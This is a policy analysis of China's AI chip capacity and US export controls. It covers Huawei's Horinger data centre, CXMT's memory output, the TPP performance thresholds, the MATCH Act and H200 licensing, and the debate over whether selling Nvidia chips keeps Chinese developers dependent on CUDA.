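Estimates of chip production rely on leaks and assumptions about yield, but data centres can be seen in satellite images. Epoch AI has used these images to follow Huawei's site at Horinger since workers began clearing the land in October 2023. One building was running by June 2025, with 19,000 H100-equivalents. Two more had opened by August 2026, bringing the total to 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for the computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $6.4 billion.

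The analysts use details such as water vapour above the cooling towers, or streaks that moving fans leave in the images, to judge when a building is in use. They estimate power from the cooling equipment and compute from the chips Huawei probably installed, mostly 910Bs and 910Cs. The images are good evidence that Huawei can build and power a large site, but analysts can't use them to confirm how many chips are inside or who made the dies.

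Horinger holds the equivalent of about 15% of Huawei's estimated 2025 output. It uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a cluster of actual H100s needs roughly 1.25 kilowatts before cooling. China has plenty of electricity, so this inefficiency is unlikely to limit Huawei much, but it makes a Chinese cluster of a given capacity larger and easier to see from above.

Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 megawatts in early 2028, when a building for Ascend 950 chips should open. By then the site should show more directly what Huawei can make without TSMC's dies and the foreign stockpile.

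### The case for faster Chinese growth

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us", as Blablová and Rahman reported. He had a commercial interest in looser export rules, but later evidence from the memory industry partly supports his view. CXMT's share of global DRAM revenue doubled to 10% in the year to mid-2026. Its HBM3E yield also compares well with its rivals' early results. 장 cites reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of only 10–20% when they began mass production in 2024. Some in the Chinese industry expect CXMT's yield to reach 50–70% by the second quarter of 2027.

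The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji argues that the hard part is making a first working product, and that Chinese companies are good at expanding production. This is plausible for memory, where CXMT has already grown quickly. But Epoch AI's projection for 2028 already includes better yields and far more wafers. If CXMT and XMC produced twice as much usable HBM as projected, the memory gap would fall from 11-fold to 5.5-fold, and Huawei would reach 2% of Nvidia's output instead of 1%.

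Epoch AI also considered a much more optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at least 13 times its total for 2026. That would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but the US government could no longer treat it as marginal.

To catch up further, Huawei needs better chips as well as more memory. It plans to stack one logic die on another, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors in the same area with a process limited to 5 to 7 nm. Huawei reports that partial stacking raised transistor density by 54% in its 2026 phone chip. Export controls still allow China to buy the machines that bond and align the layers, most of which come from European companies, but the US restricts some of the tools for making the vertical connections.

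An AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip because it is larger and hotter. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, both dies would work in about half of phone-die pairs, but in only about 1% of pairs of 800 mm² dies. Huawei doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack logic in 2028, using dies from a more advanced process.

Signs of faster growth should appear in memory first. Large shipments of the 144-gigabyte version of Huawei's 950DT would suggest that CXMT had mastered taller stacks. The stockpile of foreign memory should be gone by 2027, so if Huawei's total output still rises that year, either Chinese factories or smugglers must have replaced the lost memory. Teardowns could show which. For logic chips, the clearest sign would be SMIC making advanced chips in volume on Chinese lithography machines before 2030. However, the opening of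 CXMT's HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year, which is a sign against faster growth.

### Pending rules on chipmaking tools

The MATCH Act, the main proposal in Washington, would close the servicing gap. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would give US agencies 60 days to list the tools and Chinese factories it covers. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the sponsors describe the targets as chokepoint equipment that China can't produce for itself, such as DUV immersion machines.

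If an ally didn't adopt matching rules on sales and servicing within the 150 days, the United States would impose them itself through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Under the bill, this authority would cover a foreign machine with any controlled American content, which probably means almost every modern chipmaking tool.

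ChinaTalk expects the law to leave future presidents very little room to relax the controls. That would be a large change, since the executive branch can loosen current controls at any time. But the House version, as introduced in April 2026, would expire after five years.

It is uncertain how much damage a servicing ban would do. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the affected machines would stop working within a year, but doubts this. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, who could go on doing the same work for Chinese employers. Spare parts would be a bigger problem. DUV machines need new lasers from time to time, and the main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might replace these suppliers. Chinese factories have no domestic alternative to ASML's machines ready, so a successful ban could set SMIC and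 CXMT back by years. It would also give them a stronger reason to buy Chinese tools wherever these exist.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill together with two measures on finished chips (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Days later, Senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

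The strongest resistance comes from the Netherlands. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. In December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose business.

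The United States has tried and failed to force allies to follow its trade restrictions before. In 1982 President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considers a repeat less likely because Washington has negotiated over chip tools for years and the Dutch and Japanese stakes are mainly commercial.

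Delay hurts the United States in either case. The bill allows one 90-day extension, so Chinese factories could have up to eight months after it became law to buy machines and spare parts. Agencies would have to take steps against stockpiling before granting the extension, but Chinese companies collected 13 million stacks of HBM in just the last few months of 2024.

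## Export rules based on chip performance

Controls on tools and memory limit which chips China can make, and another set of US rules limits which finished chips it can buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules and decides on licences. For the fastest chips, it has mostly applied a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses a licence unless the applicant has an exceptional reason.

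Because the rules are based on performance, a wider choice of American chips does not create a loophole. The rules are less effective against chips designed to perform just below a limit, chips that companies rent out instead of selling, and chips made in China.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

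1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the higher value counts. TPP excludes the doubled speed that chipmakers often advertise for matrices in which half the entries are zero.

A designer could easily avoid a limit on TPP alone by splitting a fast chip into several slower ones and selling them together. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 mm², which gives a density of about 19.4. A small chip made with the same technology would have a much lower TPP but a similar density.

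The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) combined the two measures. For data-centre chips, the thresholds work out as follows:

| TPP | Uncontrolled | Lighter controls | Strict controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
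| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

The 2023 rule let exporters send chips in the "lighter" column to China after notifying BIS, unless BIS asked for a full application. The controls do not cover chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres if their TPP is below 4,800.

### One test for every designer

The companies' published specifications give these results for some of the main accelerators:

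| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6.0 |
| Google TPUv7 | 4,614 | 36,912 | 7.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,504 | 12,032 | 3.2 |

Every chip except the H20 is far above the 4,800 threshold. A Chinese developer who can't get a licence for the H100 will therefore face the same obstacle when buying from AMD, or from Google, which now sells TPUs to outside customers. The coverage hypothesis holds almost by definition for licensing among American designers.

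The export rules also apply to many foreign designers. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan and can ship them to China without their entering the United States. BIS still claims authority over such shipments through a version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this version still applies to shipments to any country. A start-up in Seoul whose chip had a TPP above 4,800 would need the same licence as Nvidia if it used American design software or a factory with American tools.

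More designers make the test harder to apply, because a factory may not know what an unfamiliar customer's chip is for. Huawei took advantage of this when it bought dies from TSMC through Sophgo. In January 2025 BIS began requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the strictest category, unless BIS has approved the designer or they can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS removed some ways to rebut this presumption for designers based in certain countries.

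### Chips designed to the limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first controls, which used different criteria. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a link speed of only 400 gigabytes per second, and later reduced the H100's link speed in the same way to make the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

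The 2023 rule dropped the condition about links, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400. It uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100 with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled, so its density is only 2.9. With the same TPP on a die of 740 mm² or less, its density would have reached 3.2 and the chip would have been controlled. AMD also made a reduced chip for China, the MI308.

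The H20 also shows that TPP does not account for memory speed. It has 15% of the H100's TPP but can read its memory 19% faster. Consider a model with 70 billion weights, each stored as an 8-bit number. The weights take up 70 gigabytes, which fits on either chip. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all the weights and perform about 140 billion operations. Reading the weights takes longer than the operations on both chips, so memory speed limits the H20 to 57 tokens per second (4,000 gigabytes per second ÷ 70 gigabytes) and the H100 to 48.

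A chip that serves several users at once can read each weight once for all of them, so with enough users its arithmetic speed limits its output. The H20 reaches that limit at about 2,100 tokens per second across all users, and the H100 at about 14,100. On these figures, the H20 is faster for up to 44 simultaneous users, and the H100 is faster beyond that. The calculation leaves out the stored text of each conversation, which the chip also has to read. Including it would favour the H20. The H100 is nearly seven times as fast for training or for processing long prompts.

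In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and applied the same requirement to any chip with the H20's memory or link speed. Later that year it began granting licences in return for 15% of the revenue. TPP still doesn't measure memory. This omission matters more as more companies design chips, because they balance arithmetic and memory differently, and two chips with the same TPP may perform very differently at inference.

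### Rented chips and the diffusion rule

An export rule applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad. Renting a captive chip, such as Amazon's Trainium, to a foreign customer over the internet involves neither. As captive chips became more common, the original rules therefore covered a smaller share of American compute.

BIS partly closed this gap in November 2026. It now requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 760 H100s or 325 TPUv7s. Because the threshold is in TPP, an operator can't avoid it by mixing brands. But the requirement depends on an export or a transfer abroad, so it is less clear that it covers chips that never leave the United States. The rules apply more simply to the TPUs Google has begun selling, since a TPU shipped to a customer's building abroad comes under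 the ordinary test.

The Biden administration had tried a broader solution in January 2025. Its AI diffusion rule required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and trusted companies, and also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Most other countries could each have imported chips totalling 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, from any designer. A worldwide licence requirement would have left fewer countries through which buyers could obtain chips for China.

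Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same document added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

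### Chips designed and made in China

On the day it abandoned the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warned companies against using Huawei's accelerators. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) covers Chinese-designed chips above the performance limits and names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The legal argument is that Huawei probably designed the chips with American software, had them made on equipment derived from American technology, or both. Huawei would then have needed a licence to send the design to the factory, and the factory would have needed another to send back the finished chips.

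If they had no such licences, the chips are the product of a violation. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows of a violation to buy, sell, finance, service or use the item, and the penalties include prison. BIS makes an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test it. The list of chips is not exhaustive. The newer Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000 according to Huawei's published specifications, so the same argument would apply to it.

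On this reading, a Chinese company may need American permission to buy a Chinese accelerator. In practice, such sales go ahead without it. China Telecom and the team in Shenzhen both published details of their work on 910Cs long after the guidance came out. Companies with business in the United States or its allies are at greater risk, because they could lose access to American technology or face prosecution. That risk may be one reason why Meituan, which operates in several countries, did not name the chips it used for LongCat.

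The guidance can therefore discourage exports of Ascend chips more than it discourages their use in China. Its legal basis may also weaken. If Chinese factories replaced their American tools and Huawei replaced its American design software, BIS could no longer argue that the chips were products of US technology.

The effect of the thresholds also depends on how many chips Huawei can supply. Its 910C has five times the TPP of the H20, the fastest chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence in 2024. A Chinese developer that can buy enough 910Cs loses little if it is denied a slower chip, but many developers can't buy enough because supplies of processors and memory are limited.

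### The January 2026 rule for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out the decision on January 15. These chips still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of refusing them by default.

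The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. By adding memory speed, BIS partly addressed the problem that the H20 had exposed. The MI325X's TPP is within half a per cent of the limit, while the H200's is three-quarters of it. To treat the two companies alike, BIS had to set the limit for the chip with the higher peak speed. That left room for an Nvidia chip about a third faster than the H200, although the AMD chip's higher peak speed may not make it faster by the same margin in practice.

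BIS's summary limits the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The amended regulation does not repeat this condition, but its volume cap has a similar effect. For each product, the total TPP a company exports to China may not exceed half the TPP it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. A new chip designed for China alone would have no allowance, because it would have no American sales. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers for domestic use, it could export 500,000 to China, with nearly as much compute as Huawei's estimated output for 2025.

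The cap works well with several vendors. Each new qualifying product adds its own allowance, but China's total can't exceed half of the American total for the same products. Chips that a company keeps in its own data centers may get no allowance. Amazon's Trainium2, for example, has a TPP of about 10,700 and would meet the performance limits, but Amazon rents it out instead of shipping it to customers. Once American buyers move to newer chips, the allowance for an older one stops growing.

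The seller must also certify that exports won't delay any American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. It must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks. If the buyer rents out the chips, the seller must name any remote users from China or seven other countries.

Another condition bars users of rented chips from transferring the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop Chinese developers that release their models openly, such as DeepSeek and Meituan, from doing so with any model trained on rented H200s.

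Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips match the specifications in the application. The testing must take place in the United States, and only exports from there qualify for case-by-case review, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan must pass through the United States on its way to China. BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments sent directly from Taiwan or another country, as well as sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China.

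### Sales since January and the bills in Congress

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, that revenue represents 80,000 H200s, which would provide about as much peak compute as Huawei's entire data centre at Horinger.

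Congress may soon restrict such sales by law. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks added his AI OVERWATCH Act to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the measure in the final defence bill, but it was not yet law.

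The review period would make licences slower and less certain even if Congress never blocked one. It would also limit the president's freedom to reverse policy, as the government did with the H20 and the H200. Lawmakers dropped a related proposal, the Gain AI Act, from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

The ban would apply to other chipmakers as well as Nvidia. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, slightly less than Google's TPUv7, so any TPP threshold low enough to cover the B200 would also cover the TPUv7.

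## Selling US chips to keep foreign developers on CUDA

Nvidia and several of President Trump's advisers have argued that selling American chips to China will keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's CUDA software, and that blocking sales will push them to Huawei. Supporters of the ban before Congress believe the United States gains by withholding its best accelerators. The case for selling depends on how hard it is for developers to leave CUDA, so every port to another maker's chip is evidence for or against it.

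### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of this strategy. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as saying "Winning the AI race = market share", and argues against his view.

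*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in spring 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supports part of the argument, mainly on financial grounds. It argues that American chipmakers need worldwide sales to pay for each new generation of chips, and that a ban gives Chinese companies both a reason to replace American suppliers and a market to sell to. But ITIF would keep the controls on chipmaking tools, because it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish".

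The full argument is that developers who can buy Nvidia's chips keep writing software for CUDA. That software doesn't run on other companies' chips, so they buy from Nvidia again. On this view, their dependence brings American companies revenue and gives the US government leverage. When Nvidia can't sell to them, their money and engineering effort go to Huawei instead and improve its chips and software.

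### How firmly CUDA holds developers

Chinese developers trained 100 of the 103 models they created in 2024 on American hardware, according to AI Frontiers. Dependence on CUDA could explain this, but so could a preference for the fastest chips available, since developers had few good alternatives. The count covers only training and gives small and large models equal weight. Meituan and China Telecom have since pre-trained large models on Chinese chips, so the figure is out of date as a guide to what Chinese developers can do, though most of them may still prefer Nvidia.

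AI Frontiers uses the same figure to argue against the advocates. All 100 models were Chinese, and some now compete with American ones. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models. Nvidia's large share of the Chinese chip market did not give American developers a large share of the model market.

Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* accepts that developers have reasons to stay with CUDA. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades refining it, and engineers have built up expertise and large libraries of code. But the article compares selling chips to selling generators rather than electricity. A power company can cut off a customer or raise the price at any time, whereas a generator's maker has no say in what the owner does with it, and the owner can add another brand later.

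How much the pull matters depends on the size of the buyer. Suppose a company plans to spend B on chips and could get the same work done elsewhere for a fraction r of the price. If porting its software costs S, it gains by switching when

B × (1 − r) > S.

If porting software from CUDA costs $50 million, a company spending $5 billion on chips needs to save only 1% to recover that cost, while a start-up spending $100 million needs to save 50%. These figures are illustrative, but porting costs rise much more slowly than chip budgets because a working kernel can run on any number of chips. Small developers should therefore be more likely to stay on CUDA than large ones such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, whose orders matter most to Nvidia in China.

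Just Security points out that Google and Anthropic both once relied on Nvidia's GPUs and moved most of their work elsewhere without any political pressure. Chinese developers, who are under such pressure, could presumably do the same. Advocates of chip sales can reasonably reply that Google and Anthropic had excellent chips to switch to, made by TSMC in large numbers, while Chinese developers have to make do with Ascend. By DeepSeek's own figures, an Ascend card must cost 37% as much to own and run as an Nvidia card to earn as good a return.

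That gap comes largely from hardware, which suggests that Chinese developers buy Nvidia's chips more for their speed than for CUDA. Nvidia's lead in speed doesn't depend on whether Chinese engineers are used to CUDA, so the United States doesn't need to sell chips today to preserve it.

CUDA software may not always require Nvidia hardware. Huawei is investing in technology to make CUDA work on chips other than Nvidia's, according to Just Security. If it succeeds, developers could keep writing for CUDA and buy Huawei's Ascend chips to run the code.

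### DeepSeek's two suppliers

DeepSeek appears to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important training runs, but it already serves some of its users on Huawei chips. If the United States stopped all chip sales tomorrow, DeepSeek would lose future capacity but could stay in business. It is therefore not locked in to Nvidia, even though it seems to prefer Nvidia's chips.

The timing of DeepSeek's work on Ascend, however, supports the advocates of selling chips. DeepSeek's earlier models ran properly only on CUDA at launch, and the company put serious work into Ascend when it could not buy enough Nvidia chips. Its chief executive had complained that money was never the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours strict controls. With unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, DeepSeek would have had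 much less reason to spend months on Huawei's.

US restrictions probably brought the ports forward, but the Chinese government was already committed to replacing foreign chips and might have paid for such work anyway. ITIF lists three national chip funds: 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first came eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second, so spending grew somewhat faster after the controls. This is thin evidence, because the funds cover all kinds of chips and the United States had already begun restricting Huawei in 2019.

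Renewed sales could not undo DeepSeek's work to support Huawei's Ascend chips, because the code is now public. The argument for selling US chips to keep foreign developers on CUDA was therefore stronger in 2022, when no such code existed. Sales could still weaken support for Ascend, since ports need constant upkeep and a developer with plenty of Nvidia chips might let its Ascend version fall behind.

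### Revenue and leverage

China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. ITIF notes that the restriction on the H20 in April 2025 cost the company $5.5 billion. IFP replies that manufacturing capacity, not demand, limits Nvidia's sales. Several buyers compete for every chip Nvidia can make, so a chip that isn't sold to China is sold to someone else.

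Nvidia's later results support IFP's position. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier. Licensed sales of H200-generation chips to China were $2.4 billion, or 2.2% of the total. While it is growing this fast, Nvidia doesn't need Chinese revenue to fund its next chip. It did take a loss on the H20, probably because it had designed the chip for China and few other customers wanted it. ITIF's concern would become more serious if demand outside China fell.

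Leverage here means the ability to win concessions by threatening to cut off supply. Just Security's generator comparison understates this leverage somewhat, because AI developers need more compute every year. A company that can't buy more chips could keep using the ones it has, but it would soon fall far behind its rivals. If they multiply their compute by 2.5 each year, as the world as a whole has been doing, then after one year the company would have 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years 16%.

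But customers become dependent only on suppliers they trust, and each threat to cut them off reduces that trust. Washington blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and let them resume in August, which showed Chinese buyers that their supply depended on American politics. Just Security argues that Chinese companies will respond by diversifying. Both Just Security and AI Frontiers favor renting chips to foreign developers over selling them, because a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time.

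### What Huawei gains when Nvidia can't sell

The advocates assume, in the last step of their argument, that Huawei can serve the customers Nvidia loses, but at present it mostly can't. Shortages of memory and processors limit Huawei's output, and it has no trouble selling what it makes. A Chinese company that can't buy an H200 can outbid someone else for an Ascend chip, but Huawei won't make more chips as a result. Huawei gains from higher prices rather than more sales, and it can't quickly use the extra money to buy the lithography machines and memory it lacks.

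Under the foreign availability test in US export law, a control counts as ineffective if the target country can get a product of comparable quality elsewhere, in quantities large enough to defeat the control's purpose. IFP concluded in spring 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C was not available in large enough quantities to meet this test. Huawei has increased production since, but Epoch AI estimates its 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured by computing power.

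Huawei's 910C is closer to Nvidia's H100 in quality. ITIF cited analysts who expected it to match the H100 at 60–70% of the cost. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed 60% as well. On those numbers, the same work would cost as much on the 910C as on the H100, or up to a sixth more, which a buyer without access to Nvidia would gladly pay.

ITIF also points to Huawei's progress under sanctions. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 in 2019, and by 2022 Huawei had moved production to mainland China and released the slightly better 910B. But the 910B and 910C relied on dies from TSMC, so they are poor evidence that the sanctions sped up Chinese manufacturing.

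Porting software to Ascend takes engineers' time but only a modest number of chips. The team in Shenzhen post-trained DeepSeek's largest model on about 1,000. A shortage of Ascend chips therefore hardly slows the improvement of Ascend software, while a shortage of Nvidia chips gives developers a reason to work on it. This is the strongest part of the advocates' argument. It will matter more towards 2028, when Huawei should have more chips to sell and much of the software will be ready.

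ITIF recommends selling chips so that Huawei doesn't gain Nvidia's customers, and withholding the tools Huawei's suppliers need. The second recommendation weakens the case for the first. The better the tool controls work, the fewer of those customers Huawei can serve, and the less the United States gains by selling chips to keep them.

### Beijing's response to the H20 and H200

In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, according to IFP. China already had roughly a million H20s. Together, the chips ordered had about as much peak computing power as 195,000 H100s, though the H20's fast memory made it more useful for inference than this comparison suggests. After the US government let sales resume that August, the obstacle was the Chinese government, whose energy-efficiency rules discouraged the use of some American chips and whose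 officials warned about the chips' security, according to Just Security.

McGuire thought this was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips, because Chinese companies were so short of compute. The H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, provided a test of that view. Reuters reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but in May 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, reported no H200 revenue from China and said she didn't know whether Beijing would allow any imports.

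Beijing relented slightly in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could buy some H200s if they stated how many they needed and why. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that officials were considering a total of under 200,000, less than half of what companies had requested. The companies were to use the H200s for training and prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

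Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that deliveries began that month in very small numbers, citing Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, a tenth of what Washington allowed them. Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland and let them ship chips to Hong Kong, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). But Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* noted. In November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

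| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Washington's limit, if it is 100,000 for each of the ten buyers | 1 million |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Requested by Chinese companies by July 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| Total that Beijing was considering in July 2026 | under 200,000 |
| Sold in the quarter to October 25, at an illustrative $30,000 each | 80,000 |
| Received by ByteDance and by Tencent by August 2026 | about 10,000 each |

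At $30,000 each, the stored chips would be worth $18 billion, over seven times Nvidia's reported Hopper sales to China for the quarter. The gap may exist because Nvidia or a distributor still owns most of the chips, or because the estimate of how many are in storage is too high. If the estimate is right, the stored chips have more computing power than all the chips Huawei made in 2025.

Beijing remained cautious even after it had won access to a much better chip, which makes McGuire's explanation less convincing, although officials may have been holding out for Blackwell. The Straits Times attributes the delays partly to a fear that an influx of American processors would hold back China's own chip industry. In *Game-changer?*, Feng (2026) reported that analysts thought Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

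Chinese officials thus seem to agree with Jensen Huang that Nvidia's sales would hold Huawei back, and they limit those sales for that reason. This is good evidence that he is right about the effect of sales, but it is also a serious problem for his policy, because Beijing can block chips that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell.

Chinese companies are keener on US chips than their government is. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules, according to AsiaOne. At list price, the order is worth over $35 billion, more than twice the H20 order of early 2025. These cards also run CUDA, so the order may be the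 best recent evidence that CUDA attracts Chinese buyers. But the companies may simply be so short of compute that they will take almost any chip they can get.

Opponents of the sales had expected them to be much larger. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce in a year until at least 2028. At the illustrative price above, Nvidia sold less than 3% of those 3 million in the quarter to late October. But even small sales carry some risk. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) describes an October purchase by a university with close ties to the Chinese military.

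Nvidia announced the halt in its shipments on November 17, and its forecast includes no more of them. It also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. At a hearing on December 3, Senator Tim Scott said of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Neither government ever allowed sales freely enough, or for long enough, to test the argument properly.

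### Competition in third countries

Most other countries have no Nvidia rival of their own to protect, so buyers there can choose by price, quality and delivery date. David Sacks, another adviser to President Trump, wrote in 2025 that China was exporting Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models to the Global South. Unless American technology was just as easy to buy, he warned, "we will forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, compares the situation to 5G mobile networks, where he argues that many countries chose Huawei's equipment because the United States had no comparable package to offer.

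AI Frontiers, which quotes both men, argues that the comparison fails. A country with Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's 5G software, but an Nvidia chip can run anyone's model. Many Western companies already run Chinese models on American chips. Dean Ball, the main author of President Trump's executive order on exporting American AI, has acknowledged that the United States could end up subsidising data centres abroad that run Chinese models. He suggests that American model developers work with chipmakers and data-centre operators to build and run services abroad.

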